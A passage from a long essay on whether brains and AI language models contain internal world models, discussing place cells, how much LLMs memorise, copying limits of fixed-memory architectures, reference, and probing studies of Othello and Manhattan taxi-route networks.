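Mistakes are harder for Salay to explain. A cat in a forest sees a distant tree stump and hisses as it would at a dog. A defender of internal models would say that something in the cat's brain represented a dog. Salay replies that there is only the cat's whole response to the stump, which an observer calls a mistake after seeing how cats behave around dogs. She thinks it is confused to look for a brain state that caused the mistake, because parts of a system don't cause the whole to act. For example, the movement of the lungs doesn't cause breathing, because it is part of breathing.

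This is true of lungs, but a part can also affect what the whole does next, as when a faulty heart valve makes someone faint. Scrub jays, which bury food and come back for it, raise another difficulty. Salay says that a jay simply feels drawn to dig in one place and not another, but experiments suggest that jays also take into account what they buried and how old it is. A record of what, where and when explains this more easily than a separate urge for each hiding place.

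### What place cells show

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky first reported place cells, like those in the chickadee's hippocampus, in rats in 1971. What researchers measure is a correlation between firing and location. Suppose a cell fires on average ten times a second at the east end of a track and once a second at the west end, and then fires three times in half a second. If the firing varies randomly around these averages, three spikes are about 11 times as likely at the east end:

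$$\left(\frac{10}{1}\right)^{3} e^{-(5-0.5)} \approx 11$$

An experimenter can combine the activity of many such cells to work out fairly accurately where the rat is. This shows that the experimenter can use the cells, as an onlooker can use tree rings to tell a tree's age, but not that the rat uses the cells.

To find out whether the animal uses them, researchers have to intervene. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual environment and lick for a reward at a certain location. Using light to activate a small number of place cells for important locations changed where the mice licked. So the cells help guide behaviour, which nobody has yet shown for the chickadees' barcodes.

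Evidence also suggests that place cells can stand in for places where the animal isn't. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when rats paused at a fork in a maze, activity in the hippocampus corresponded to positions farther down one path and then the other. Shea argues that the connections between place cells match the distances between places, and that the rat uses this match to choose a route. If he is right, place cells guide the rat as a floor plan guides a robot, and they pass Ramsey's test.

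What the cells represent remains a matter of interpretation. Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues showed in 2017 that when rats used a joystick to change the pitch of a sound, some of the cells that fire at particular places also fired at particular pitches. One could say that these cells represent places and do something else during other tasks, or that they represent position on any scale that matters to the task. Egan would say that the choice depends on what one wants to explain.

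Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in *Neural Representations Observed* (2018) that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons. Marco Facchin answered in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that researchers have recorded no activity, at any scale, that meets the full definition of a map-like representation. They disagree more about how much a state must do to count as a representation than about the recordings.

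The psychologist Russell Poldrack argues on more theoretical grounds in *The Physics of Representation* (2021) that any intelligent system must contain representations that reflect the structure of the world. He points out that a picture of only 100 black or white dots has about $10^{30}$ possible patterns, so no animal could learn a separate response to each. That does mean a brain has to rely on regularities. But Herbert also relied on the regularities of offices, such as cans staying where people leave them, without containing a model of any office.

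### Barenholtz on brains and LLMs

In *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*, the psychologist Elan Barenholtz denies that either brains or LLMs contain a world model. He notes that white paper indoors reflects less light than coal outdoors, yet the paper looks white and the coal black. Most scientists explain this by saying the brain infers what the surface is like and keeps a model of it. Barenholtz questions why the brain would need a model. If the light reaching the eye contains enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could use that information to control behaviour directly. He thinks the brain works like an LLM, which writes one word at a time and feeds each word back in to produce the next. On this account, how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move through it rather than a measurement in an inner model.

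His question has a practical answer. Suppose someone meets paper in 100 kinds of lighting and can do 20 different things with it. Linking each kind of lighting directly to each action takes 2,000 links. If every kind of lighting instead leads to one state that tracks white paper, and that state leads to each action, 120 links are enough. The state also lets a person who learns a new use for paper apply it in any of those kinds of lighting.

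Barenholtz could accept that the brain has such a state and insist that it is only a cue for action. But a cue can be wrong, as anyone who has walked into a glass door knows. A state that depends on the door, guides the walker and sometimes misleads him is close to what most people in this debate mean by a representation. Feeding each output back in doesn't rule out a model either, since a system can do that and still keep track of things internally. (Barenholtz knows of the studies in which researchers read the positions of cities out of an LLM's internal activity, but he doesn't accept that they reveal a world model.)

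### Does particularity make representations tools?

A detail that no pattern predicts can still be stored, and what is stored can represent it, as the daughter's phone number on the nurse's notepad does. So even if people respond to unique details that no compact model contains, it doesn't follow that some thinking happens without representations. Salay's point about missing context is true of the sentence "the cat is on the mat", but a film of the cat is also a representation, and it keeps far more of the context.

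What thought is made of doesn't depend on how predictable its subject is, which is another reason to think that unique detail doesn't settle the matter. If nothing unexpected ever happened on a ward and every patient recovered on schedule, Fodor and Brooks would still disagree about the nurses there. Fodor would say that they think in an inner code, and Brooks would say that they can do much of their work by looking at what is in front of them.

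The critic has a better argument from individual identity. Suppose the nurse goes home and thinks about the man she looked after. If she had looked after his exact copy instead, every pattern in her brain could be the same, but she would be thinking about someone else. Her memory is like the file the two robot vacuum cleaners shared. Who it is about depends partly on which man she met, and that is a fact about her past, not something else stored in her memory.

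This is awkward for anyone who believes that a thought is complete inside the head, but not for everyone who believes that people think in representations. Fodor himself came to hold that an inner symbol's meaning depends on its causal connections with things outside. The nurse at home also illustrates Clark and Toribio's point. The man isn't there, so she needs something to stand in for him, and her earlier contact with him makes it a memory of him and not of his copy.

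The case for thought without representation is stronger at the bedside, where the nurse can simply look at her patient, but it still has trouble explaining some mistakes. Suppose the night staff have swapped two beds. She will greet the wrong man by her patient's name and tell him that she has rung his daughter. Salay could call the greeting a mistake without positing a mistaken state behind it, but that wouldn't explain why the nurse will keep making related mistakes, such as asking him about the crossword, until someone tells her about the beds. The simplest explanation is that she has taken him for someone else, and so is representing him wrongly even though he is right in front of her.

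Identity therefore supports a weaker claim than step 5, namely that thinking about a particular person requires a connection with that person as well as a representation.

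## Do AI models keep particulars or only patterns?

In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier kept a single image for regions it treated as similar, including these three labels. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) compares LLMs to this copier. Chiang imagines someone who is about to lose the internet and has room to store only 1% of its text. A program that kept the statistical regularities could answer questions about the text but could never quote it, "because the words aren't what's being stored". If asked about a detail it had lost, it would produce something plausible, and Chiang thinks this is why LLMs make things up.

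If Chiang is right, LLMs keep patterns and lose particulars, and the loss is hard to notice because an invented detail reads as well as a real one. He said the comparison would no longer apply if models began to write text good enough to train new models. Developers have since trained models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, partly on text that other models wrote, but this test measures the quality of the writing more than what the models remember. A model could write excellent arithmetic exercises without remembering any from its training.

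An LLM holds information in its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and in its context, which is the text it is currently processing. Chiang's comparison is about the weights.

### Why rare cases have to be memorised

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a system that learns to classify things has to memorise some of its examples. He measures this by asking what difference one example makes:

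$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the learning method, $S$ is the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same set without example $i$, and $h$ is the trained model. Suppose that networks trained with a photograph of a kiwi label it "bird" 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 15% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.8, so the networks have memorised the label rather than generalising from other birds.

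A photograph that resembles nothing else in the training set might be a one-off or the first example of a type that will turn up again, and the two can't be distinguished from one example. Memorising a one-off gains the learner almost nothing, but failing to memorise the other kind means getting later examples of that type wrong, so the learner does best to memorise both. This matters when rare types together make up a large share of the data, as they do in collections of photographs and text. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 types of very unequal frequency and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. The best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

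*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites experiments on images and language that support the theory, but questions whether all the formal results extend to typical datasets. Feldman also points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any one example. One such method reached 82.7% accuracy on a set of images, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. These methods also disrupt training in other ways, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole gap. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can also combine memorised rare features in new ways.

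So a good learner is more like Borges's Funes, who remembered every detail, than the case for forgetting suggests. But Feldman's learner memorises only a label, which takes about three bits if there are ten to choose from, and it does so because the case might recur. By his argument, a hospital's system has a reason to remember the one patient who reacted badly to a common antibiotic, but not what he said about the tea.

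### How much fits in the weights

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small LLMs could memorise by training them on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the pieces into which LLMs divide text) drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits. As the training sets grew, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits for each of its parameters (adjustable numbers).

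A model can predict much of an ordinary passage without having memorised it, just as it may calculate $2^{100}$ without having memorised the answer. Morris and colleagues therefore count a passage as memorised only to the extent that the trained model can encode it more briefly than a reference model with good general knowledge can. They found that models memorised passages until they reached their capacity, then stored less about individual passages and began to predict new text better. They tentatively suggest that this happens because a model without space for separate records has to find what the passages share. This finding supports the case for forgetting better than Borges's story does.

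One recent model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If it can store 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it can memorize almost nothing of an average passage. The 3.6 figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters and isn't a universal constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels. These lower estimates would leave even less room.

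But a model doesn't have to divide its capacity equally among texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in a large collection of books, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the model can produce a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the Harry Potter book. Chance can't explain this, because Llama models produced nothing comparable for books published after their training, apart from stock phrases and famous quotations.

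Large models have enough space for this. Llama 2 might compress a novel to 356,000 bits. If a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model as large as Llama 3.1 70B, the compressed novel would fill about one part in 700,000 of that model's capacity.

Chiang's claim that an exact match will never turn up is therefore false, but a weaker version holds. Cooper and colleagues suspected that models would memorise popular books more because copies and quotations of them appear in many places. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their training text, and when the dataset was large enough, their models reproduced passages from it hardly more often than passages they had never seen. The weights seem to keep the particulars that people have repeated, and are much less likely to keep a remark that appears once, in one patient's chart.

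### Copying a hundred random words

Text in the context doesn't have to be famous. Suppose that it consists of 100 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and that a model has to repeat them. Each token carries $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so the string carries about 1,561. Some models, of which Mamba is the best known, read text into a memory of fixed size and update it with every token. A memory of $m$ bits can be in $2^m$ different states. If two strings leave it in the same state, the model will give the same answer for both, and at least one answer will be wrong. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that the share of random strings on which such a model fails is more than

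$$1 - \frac{2^m}{D^L}$$

where $D$ is the size of the vocabulary and $L$ the length of the string. A memory only ten bits too small, at 1,551 bits, fails on about 99.9% of them.

Transformers, the design behind most LLMs, avoid this limit because their memory grows with the text. They keep an entry for every token, and a mechanism called attention lets them search the entries. To copy a string, a transformer can find where its last few tokens occurred earlier and output whatever came next. This works unless those few tokens appear more than once in the original string.

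Real fixed memories are usually much larger than 1,561 bits. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens, so the proof doesn't show that models like Mamba fail at ordinary lengths, but their experiments show that they do. Transformers learned to copy from about a hundredth as many examples as the fixed-memory models needed. When the researchers trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and then gave them longer ones, the accuracy of the fixed-memory models dropped to zero almost at once. They also gave ready-trained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Transformers did far better than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text, and so were better by the standard that equates understanding with compression.

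Designers now combine attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size memory. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Granite-4.0-H among the hybrid models in use, and cites evidence that a small proportion of attention layers recovers much of the recall lost with fixed-size memory. A model can guess many words of a passage from the words before them, so to measure what a fixed-size memory retains, *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares how well a model copies a passage it has read with how well it predicts the same passage without having read it.

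Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what each part of a hybrid contributes. They gave two small models a text, erased either the attention entries or the fixed memory, and then asked a question. The models kept 64–98% of their usual accuracy at looking up an item with only the attention entries, but got none right with only the fixed memory. The results were reversed when the text included an instruction to answer in a particular language. With only the fixed memory, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy at following it. With only the attention entries, a model instructed to answer in French could identify the language as French, but did so in English.

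The fixed memory's mistakes resemble human ones. After a list containing "bed", "tired" and "dream", models that had only the fixed memory often wrongly identified "sleep" as a word from the list, as people do. After "sunflower" and "moonlight", they made the same mistake with "sunlight". They had stored the parts of the words but not which parts belonged together.

Erasing half of a model's memory creates a condition that was absent from training, which could itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention entries from one text with the fixed memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first text and the language came from the second. This division resembles complementary learning systems in the brain, except that both parts process the text at the same time and neither trains the other.

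*Titans* (2025) adds a third kind of memory, a small network that keeps learning while the model is in use and changes most when the text is surprising. The paper reports that the model can handle more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) objects that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce. The small network has a fixed number of weights, so the counting argument applies to it too. Surprise is also an imperfect guide to importance, as it is in brains.

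### What a model has learned but can't use

In experiments that began in the 1920s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food in it. When they were hungry later, they went straight to the food. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that AI models are poor at this kind of learning, where information becomes useful only later. A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can say whom Plato taught, but it will often fail to say who taught Aristotle. It can answer both questions when the sentence is in its context.

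Their clearest experiment uses codebooks, each of which assigns code symbols to 40 ordinary ones. The training documents included complete codebooks and messages encoded with them, but some entries in some codebooks never appeared in an encoded message. The trained model could recite these entries, and it could use them when the codebook was in its context. Without the codebook, its accuracy on messages made up of these entries was close to zero. When the researchers put the original document back into the context, mixed with irrelevant ones, the model encoded the messages very well.

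This problem differs from that of the patient's crossword, which a record designed around pneumonia would have left out. The codebook model had left nothing out, but what it learned was tied to the tasks it was trained on. If a system keeps the original episode, the episode can be used later for purposes nobody chose in advance. This helps most when facts are hard to infer from patterns. In a dataset where similar things had similar properties, a model without retrieval could infer many of the reversed facts anyway.

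The retrieval in these experiments was artificial, because the system always received at least one document with the information it needed. In practice, finding that document among millions would be a large part of the job. The models also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. When no training document showed a fact and its reversal together, retrieval raised accuracy on the reversals to only about 12%. In mazes, retrieval helped an agent find objects that it had passed but never sought, though the agent still failed often.

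### Dropping detail or inventing it

Designers of video prediction systems face a similar choice about unpredictable details. Suppose a camera films the pneumonia patient in bed. A system can predict that he will still be there in two seconds, but not exactly how the sheet will crease. LeCun's JEPA design predicts an embedding of the next moment rather than a picture of it, so it can leave out the creases. A video generator has to draw them somewhere. Averaging all the ways the sheet might lie would produce a blur, so the generator draws one possible arrangement.

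The extra detail in the generator's picture isn't a record of anything. Like the number on the Xerox copy, it is sharp but may be wrong. The version of Project Genie that Google released in January 2026 runs for at most 60 seconds before its worlds start to break down, Mint reports, and the next aisle of a simulated shop doesn't exist until the user walks into it. Marble, from World Labs, does preserve particulars, though of an invented place. It creates the whole space at the start, so things stay where they were when the user looks away.

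JEPA has the opposite risk. Its encoder may discard the restless movement of the patient's hand if that movement doesn't help predict what the designers train it to predict. Training rewards the encoder for keeping a common sign of delirium, but probably not for keeping a habit peculiar to this man. The medical example is realistic because the first partner of LeCun's company is Nabla, a health-technology start-up. Mint describes what the company hopes to build but gives no test results.

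### Do people compress less than LLMs?

People also discard most detail, so the question is whether they or the models discard more. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s for 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as how good an example of a bird a robin is. An algorithm sorted the embeddings of these items from more than 40 models into as many clusters as there were human categories. The clusters matched the human categories at about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did worse within categories. For most of them, the correlation between human ratings of how typical an item is and the closeness of its embedding to that of the category's name was below 0.2.

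Shani and colleagues then scored human categories and model clusters for efficiency:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

Shani and colleagues score a set of categories by adding two terms. The first is the number of bits that an item's category $C$ provides about which item $X$ it is. The second is $\beta D$, where $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category, and $\beta$ is the weight given to $D$, which they set to 1. A low score means compact categories. The LLMs' clusters always scored lower than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that LLMs compress aggressively while people keep more nuance.

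The comparison favours the models from the start because their clusters come from k-means, which looks for the grouping with the smallest $D$, while the human categories weren't fitted to the embeddings. In the forager's example, mushrooms of species A measured 1, 2 and 9 cm across, and those of species B measured 6, 7 and 8 cm. Grouping them by species gives a score of about 7.7. K-means would put the 9 cm mushroom with species B, for a score of about 1.8. This second grouping summarises the widths far more compactly, but it puts a mushroom with the wrong species. A high score for human categories may therefore mean only that people sort things by properties that the embeddings don't capture well.

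Other research finds that people compress efficiently. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes work by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues in which the colour words of human languages come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and telling a listener which colour is meant. The typicality result is the stronger half of Shani and colleagues' case because it doesn't depend on k-means. But it covers only models whose embeddings can be inspected, which excludes GPT-5 and Claude. It also concerns general knowledge, such as knowing that robins are typical birds, rather than memory of a particular robin.

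### Which patient does the model mean?

A model could keep every detail about a patient and still not be thinking or talking about him, since the details would fit one of Strawson's duplicates equally well. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that an LLM trained only on text need not have met someone to refer to him. They draw on the externalist tradition in philosophy, which holds that speakers can use a name to refer to someone they have never met and know little about. Most people who talk about Mahler got his name from others, who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. An LLM learned the name from text that people in this chain wrote.

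One objection is that a speaker has to intend to use the name as other speakers do, so a parrot that says "Mahler" refers to nobody. An LLM's use of the name depends on people's use in much more detail than the parrot's does. It is unsettled whether this dependence amounts to an intention or can replace one.

Even if the argument succeeds for names, much of what people refer to has no name. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) uses a game in which a speaker sees three colour chips and describes one for a listener to pick out. "The blue one" may be enough, because choosing among three chips takes only about 1.6 bits. Specifying the exact shade could take 24 bits, and someone who reads "the blue one" without seeing the chips can't recover it. The study tests how closely an LLM's representation of the words alone indicates the speaker's colour. Much everyday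 speech relies on the surroundings in this way, and the text rarely describes them.

A camera can supply some of the connection to particular people and things that a model's weights lack. An LLM's weights are the same in every conversation, so nothing in them can make "he" refer to a particular patient, but a camera pointed at him can. So can a question typed by a nurse, because she has met him. Memory extends the connection over time. If the system saves a note about the patient and reads it the next day, the note is about him because of where it came from, as the nurse's own memory is.

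Notes can still end up applied to the wrong patient if the night staff swap two beds. A system that has only yesterday's notes and a bed number will then make the same mistake as the nurse. A system that can talk to the man in the bed can ask his name, which will reveal the swap unless he is the duplicate. To rule out the duplicate, the system would need to have tracked its patient all night.

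## Does having an internal model of the world amount to understanding it?

An AI system that tracked the patient all night would need an up-to-date record of who was in which bed, which is a small world model. Good answers wouldn't prove that it had one, since a system can reach the right answers in other ways. If it did have one, we could still ask whether it understood anything about the ward.

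### Reading a model out of a network

In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau reduces the study of what goes on inside a neural network to two questions: "what does it know, and what does it use?" To answer the first, researchers record the network's activity and train a much simpler program, called a probe, to read some fact about the world from it. To answer the second, they intervene on the activity, changing it so that the probe's reading changes, and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

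In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. Each transcript was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and the network was trained only to predict a legal next move. The researchers gave it neither a board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened on C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

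They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the network's activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than its error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network but about 26% on the untrained one. If the probe itself were computing the board from the moves, it should have succeeded on the untrained network too, because that network's activity also carries some information about the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported a linear representation in the same network, so a simpler probe could also read the board.

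To intervene, Li and colleagues chose one square, decided what they wanted the probe to report there, and adjusted the network's activity $x$ in small steps:

$$x' = x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the board with the chosen square changed, $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. If the intervention had had no effect, the network's predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors about which moves were legal on the new board. They averaged 0.12 instead. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network can't have been recalling positions from its training.

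Like place cells in mice, the Othello board inside the network therefore guides behaviour and can be made to mislead. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test on seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

### A taxi driver without a map

A network can contain the current state of the world without having a coherent model of it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, which the networks learned to predict one at a time. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data included only the routes.

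The network trained on shortest routes seemed to perform very well. Nearly all the turns it predicted were legal, 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible, and a probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, to show how such measures can mislead. A program that always rates the columns as equally likely has no information about the board. But if the grid is 1,000 rows high, columns are so rarely full that the program picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A test has to look more than one move ahead to detect that the program has no information about the board.

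Their own test therefore uses whole sequences of moves. Let $L^m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the network allows after a route $s$, which in practice means giving every step a probability above 1%. Let $q(s)$ be the situation the route leads to, here an intersection and a destination, and let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations that are really possible from there. The network has recovered the map if, for every valid route,

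$$L^m(s) = L^W(q(s))$$

So two routes to the same corner, with the same destination, must have the same continuations. The network trained on shortest routes passed this test only about 10% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstruction looked much more like Manhattan.

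The missing map mattered when the researchers introduced detours, sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. When they did this at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two-thirds. The training routes average about 38 turns, so roughly two-thirds of routes would have had no detour. This suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid.

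A network trained on random routes did much better. It still completed more than 90% of its routes when detours replaced half its turns, though it failed the same-corner test half the time. Size doesn't explain the difference, because an equally large network trained on slightly varied shortest routes did badly. The Othello networks showed the same contrast. The one trained on championship games failed as soon as detours began, while the one trained on random games played almost perfectly. Expert players and efficient drivers encounter only some of the possible situations, so a network trained on their records learns little about the rest.

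This failure is the reverse of the one that critics of internal models usually describe. They say that a compact model discards too much, but the taxi network discarded too little. The way it had reached a corner affected where it thought it could go next, although that made no difference to which streets were there. A better map would have dropped this history. (A passenger might still want a record of it, to dispute the fare.)

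The results also depend on the network's design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that adding layers to networks trained on the taxi data substantially improved performance, while widening the layers hardly helped.

LLMs had similar trouble in 2024, when Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged further statements the same way only about 21% of the time. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa still called the world models of LLMs "lacking". We can't infer much from either finding about the models of late 2026, but it is worth testing any system for the gap between solving a puzzle and having a consistent picture of it.

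### The dominoes that tested for primes

Gupta and Pruthi ask what would be missing from a system whose world model was perfectly coherent. Their main example, from a 2007 book by Douglas Hofstadter, is an imaginary network of dominoes that each spring back up shortly after falling. Signals can travel along chains of dominoes, split, join and loop, so the network can work as a computer. This one tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes in a stretch set aside for the input and tips the first. Loops elsewhere check whether 2, 3, 5 and so on divide the number. Dominoes then fall along a "divisor stretch" if any of them does, or along a "prime stretch" if none does.

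Suppose an onlooker points to a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. A world model that tracks every domino can show that its neighbour never falls, nor does the neighbour's neighbour. Tracing this all the way back gives an accurate account of which dominoes pushed which, but it leaves out the explanation that covers all of them, which is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that no amount of tracking which dominoes are standing could supply that explanation.

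Someone who knows the explanation can quickly answer other questions. She can say that the domino in the divisor stretch would fall with 642 dominoes in the input, because 642 is even, but would stay up with 643, because 643 is prime. She could give the same answers for a machine with a different layout, or one made of transistors. The tracker could work out the first two answers by simulating each run, but its model of these dominoes would be no help with the other machines.

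Gupta and Pruthi's other examples concern proofs and theories. In 1990 the mathematician Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime one greater than a multiple of 4 is the sum of two squares. (641 is such a prime, and equals $25^2 + 4^2$.) Many mathematicians can easily check the steps but struggle to understand the proof, because they don't see why those steps were natural to take. Similarly, someone can picture the electrons in Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom jumping between fixed orbits without knowing why Bohr proposed the jumps. He wanted to explain why heated elements give off light only at certain frequencies, and Karl Popper thought nobody could understand the theory as a solution without knowing this problem.

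### Would a richer model do?

One could reply that the tracker has the wrong model. A model that can have a state for each domino can also have one for "the input is prime". If understanding involves compression, the model should have that state, because this one fact replaces a very long list of falls.

Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and raise two objections. If states can be as abstract as anyone likes, a defender of world models can explain away every failure by adding another state, so the theory can never be proved wrong. The theory also becomes circular, because it reduces to the claim that world models capture understanding if someone puts the understanding into the states.

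The first objection is too strong when the claim is about a particular network. The colour of an Othello square isn't in the transcript, yet Li and colleagues could look for a representation of it in the network, change that representation and predict what would happen. If a network were trained on films of the domino machine, researchers could use a probe to look for a state that separated prime inputs from the rest before any domino had moved in either of the final stretches. If changing that state made the network predict falls along the wrong stretch, the network would be using it. To show that the state represented primality, and not just whether one row of dominoes would fall, researchers would have to find that it played the same role for a machine with a different layout. They might easily fail to find this, so the claim is falsifiable.

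The circularity is harder to escape. If a world model can include any state, we can't tell whether a system understands just from knowing that it has one, because that depends on what the model contains. A model of the atom leaves out the problem Bohr was trying to solve, while a model of the history of physics would include it. But this shows only that a model needs the right contents, not that understanding is something other than having a model. Gupta and Pruthi themselves allow that AI may come to understand by means that go beyond world models or differ from them.

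The domino example also doesn't support the idea that AI misses what is particular. The tracker has every detail of the run but lacks a generalisation, so more attention to individual dominoes wouldn't help it.

### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith's criticism of AI would apply even to a system whose internal model had all the right states. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell explains his distinction between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is skill at calculation, and her examples include predicting protein structures and conversing fluently. Judgement is careful, unbiased thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where they needed judgement, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect nothing more from each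 other.

The distinction depends on Smith's view that the world doesn't come already divided into things with properties. People divide it up in ways that suit their projects. Smith called this registering the world and considered it the most important task of intelligence. The London Review of Books article *insanely complicated hopelessly inadequate* applies the point to medicine. Designers of clinical software try hard to make doctors use the same words for the same symptoms, but sometimes there is no well-defined concept for a word to refer to. The nurse's phrase "not himself today" might be an example. It is useful to the doctor even though nobody could list the states it covers.

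Smith's view exposes a limit in the Othello and taxi experiments. The rules of Othello specify 64 squares, each of which is empty, black or white. Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs a world with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. So neither experiment tests whether a network could divide up a world that nobody had divided for it. Mitchell thinks LLMs haven't had to do this either, because they get the world "on a silver platter" from human writing.

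People's ways of dividing up the world also leave things out. Smith thinks people differ from machines because people care whether they have got the world right. He wrote that computers represent the world "in ways that matter to us, not to them". Mitchell agrees, and offers as her own view that today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses other reasons to deny that AI thinks or reasons as people do.

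Caring would explain why the nurse went back for a second look at her patient, but it is less clear that caring is part of understanding him. A doctor who has stopped caring may understand pneumonia as well as she ever did, and a devoted son may not understand it at all. Smith could answer that the doctor still cares about getting the diagnosis right, even if she no longer cares about the patient. That is a lower standard, and a machine might be able to meet it. A monitoring system might check its records against the camera whenever a prediction failed, and drop a category that kept producing mistakes. Smith would say that only the system's designers cared. Mitchell's account doesn't describe a test that could settle which of them was right.

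People also often fail to meet Smith's standard. If a hospital has to choose between a careless night nurse and a reliable monitor, the nurse's capacity for judgement, which the monitor lacks, won't help the patient.

### Thinking without feeling

In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that the abilities that make up a mind can exist without one another. His first claim is that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, current AI models can replicate the kind of consciousness they depend on. His second is that current models have the qualities that real thinking and understanding require. Part one of the essay, published in September 2026, argues for the first claim and leaves the second to a sequel.

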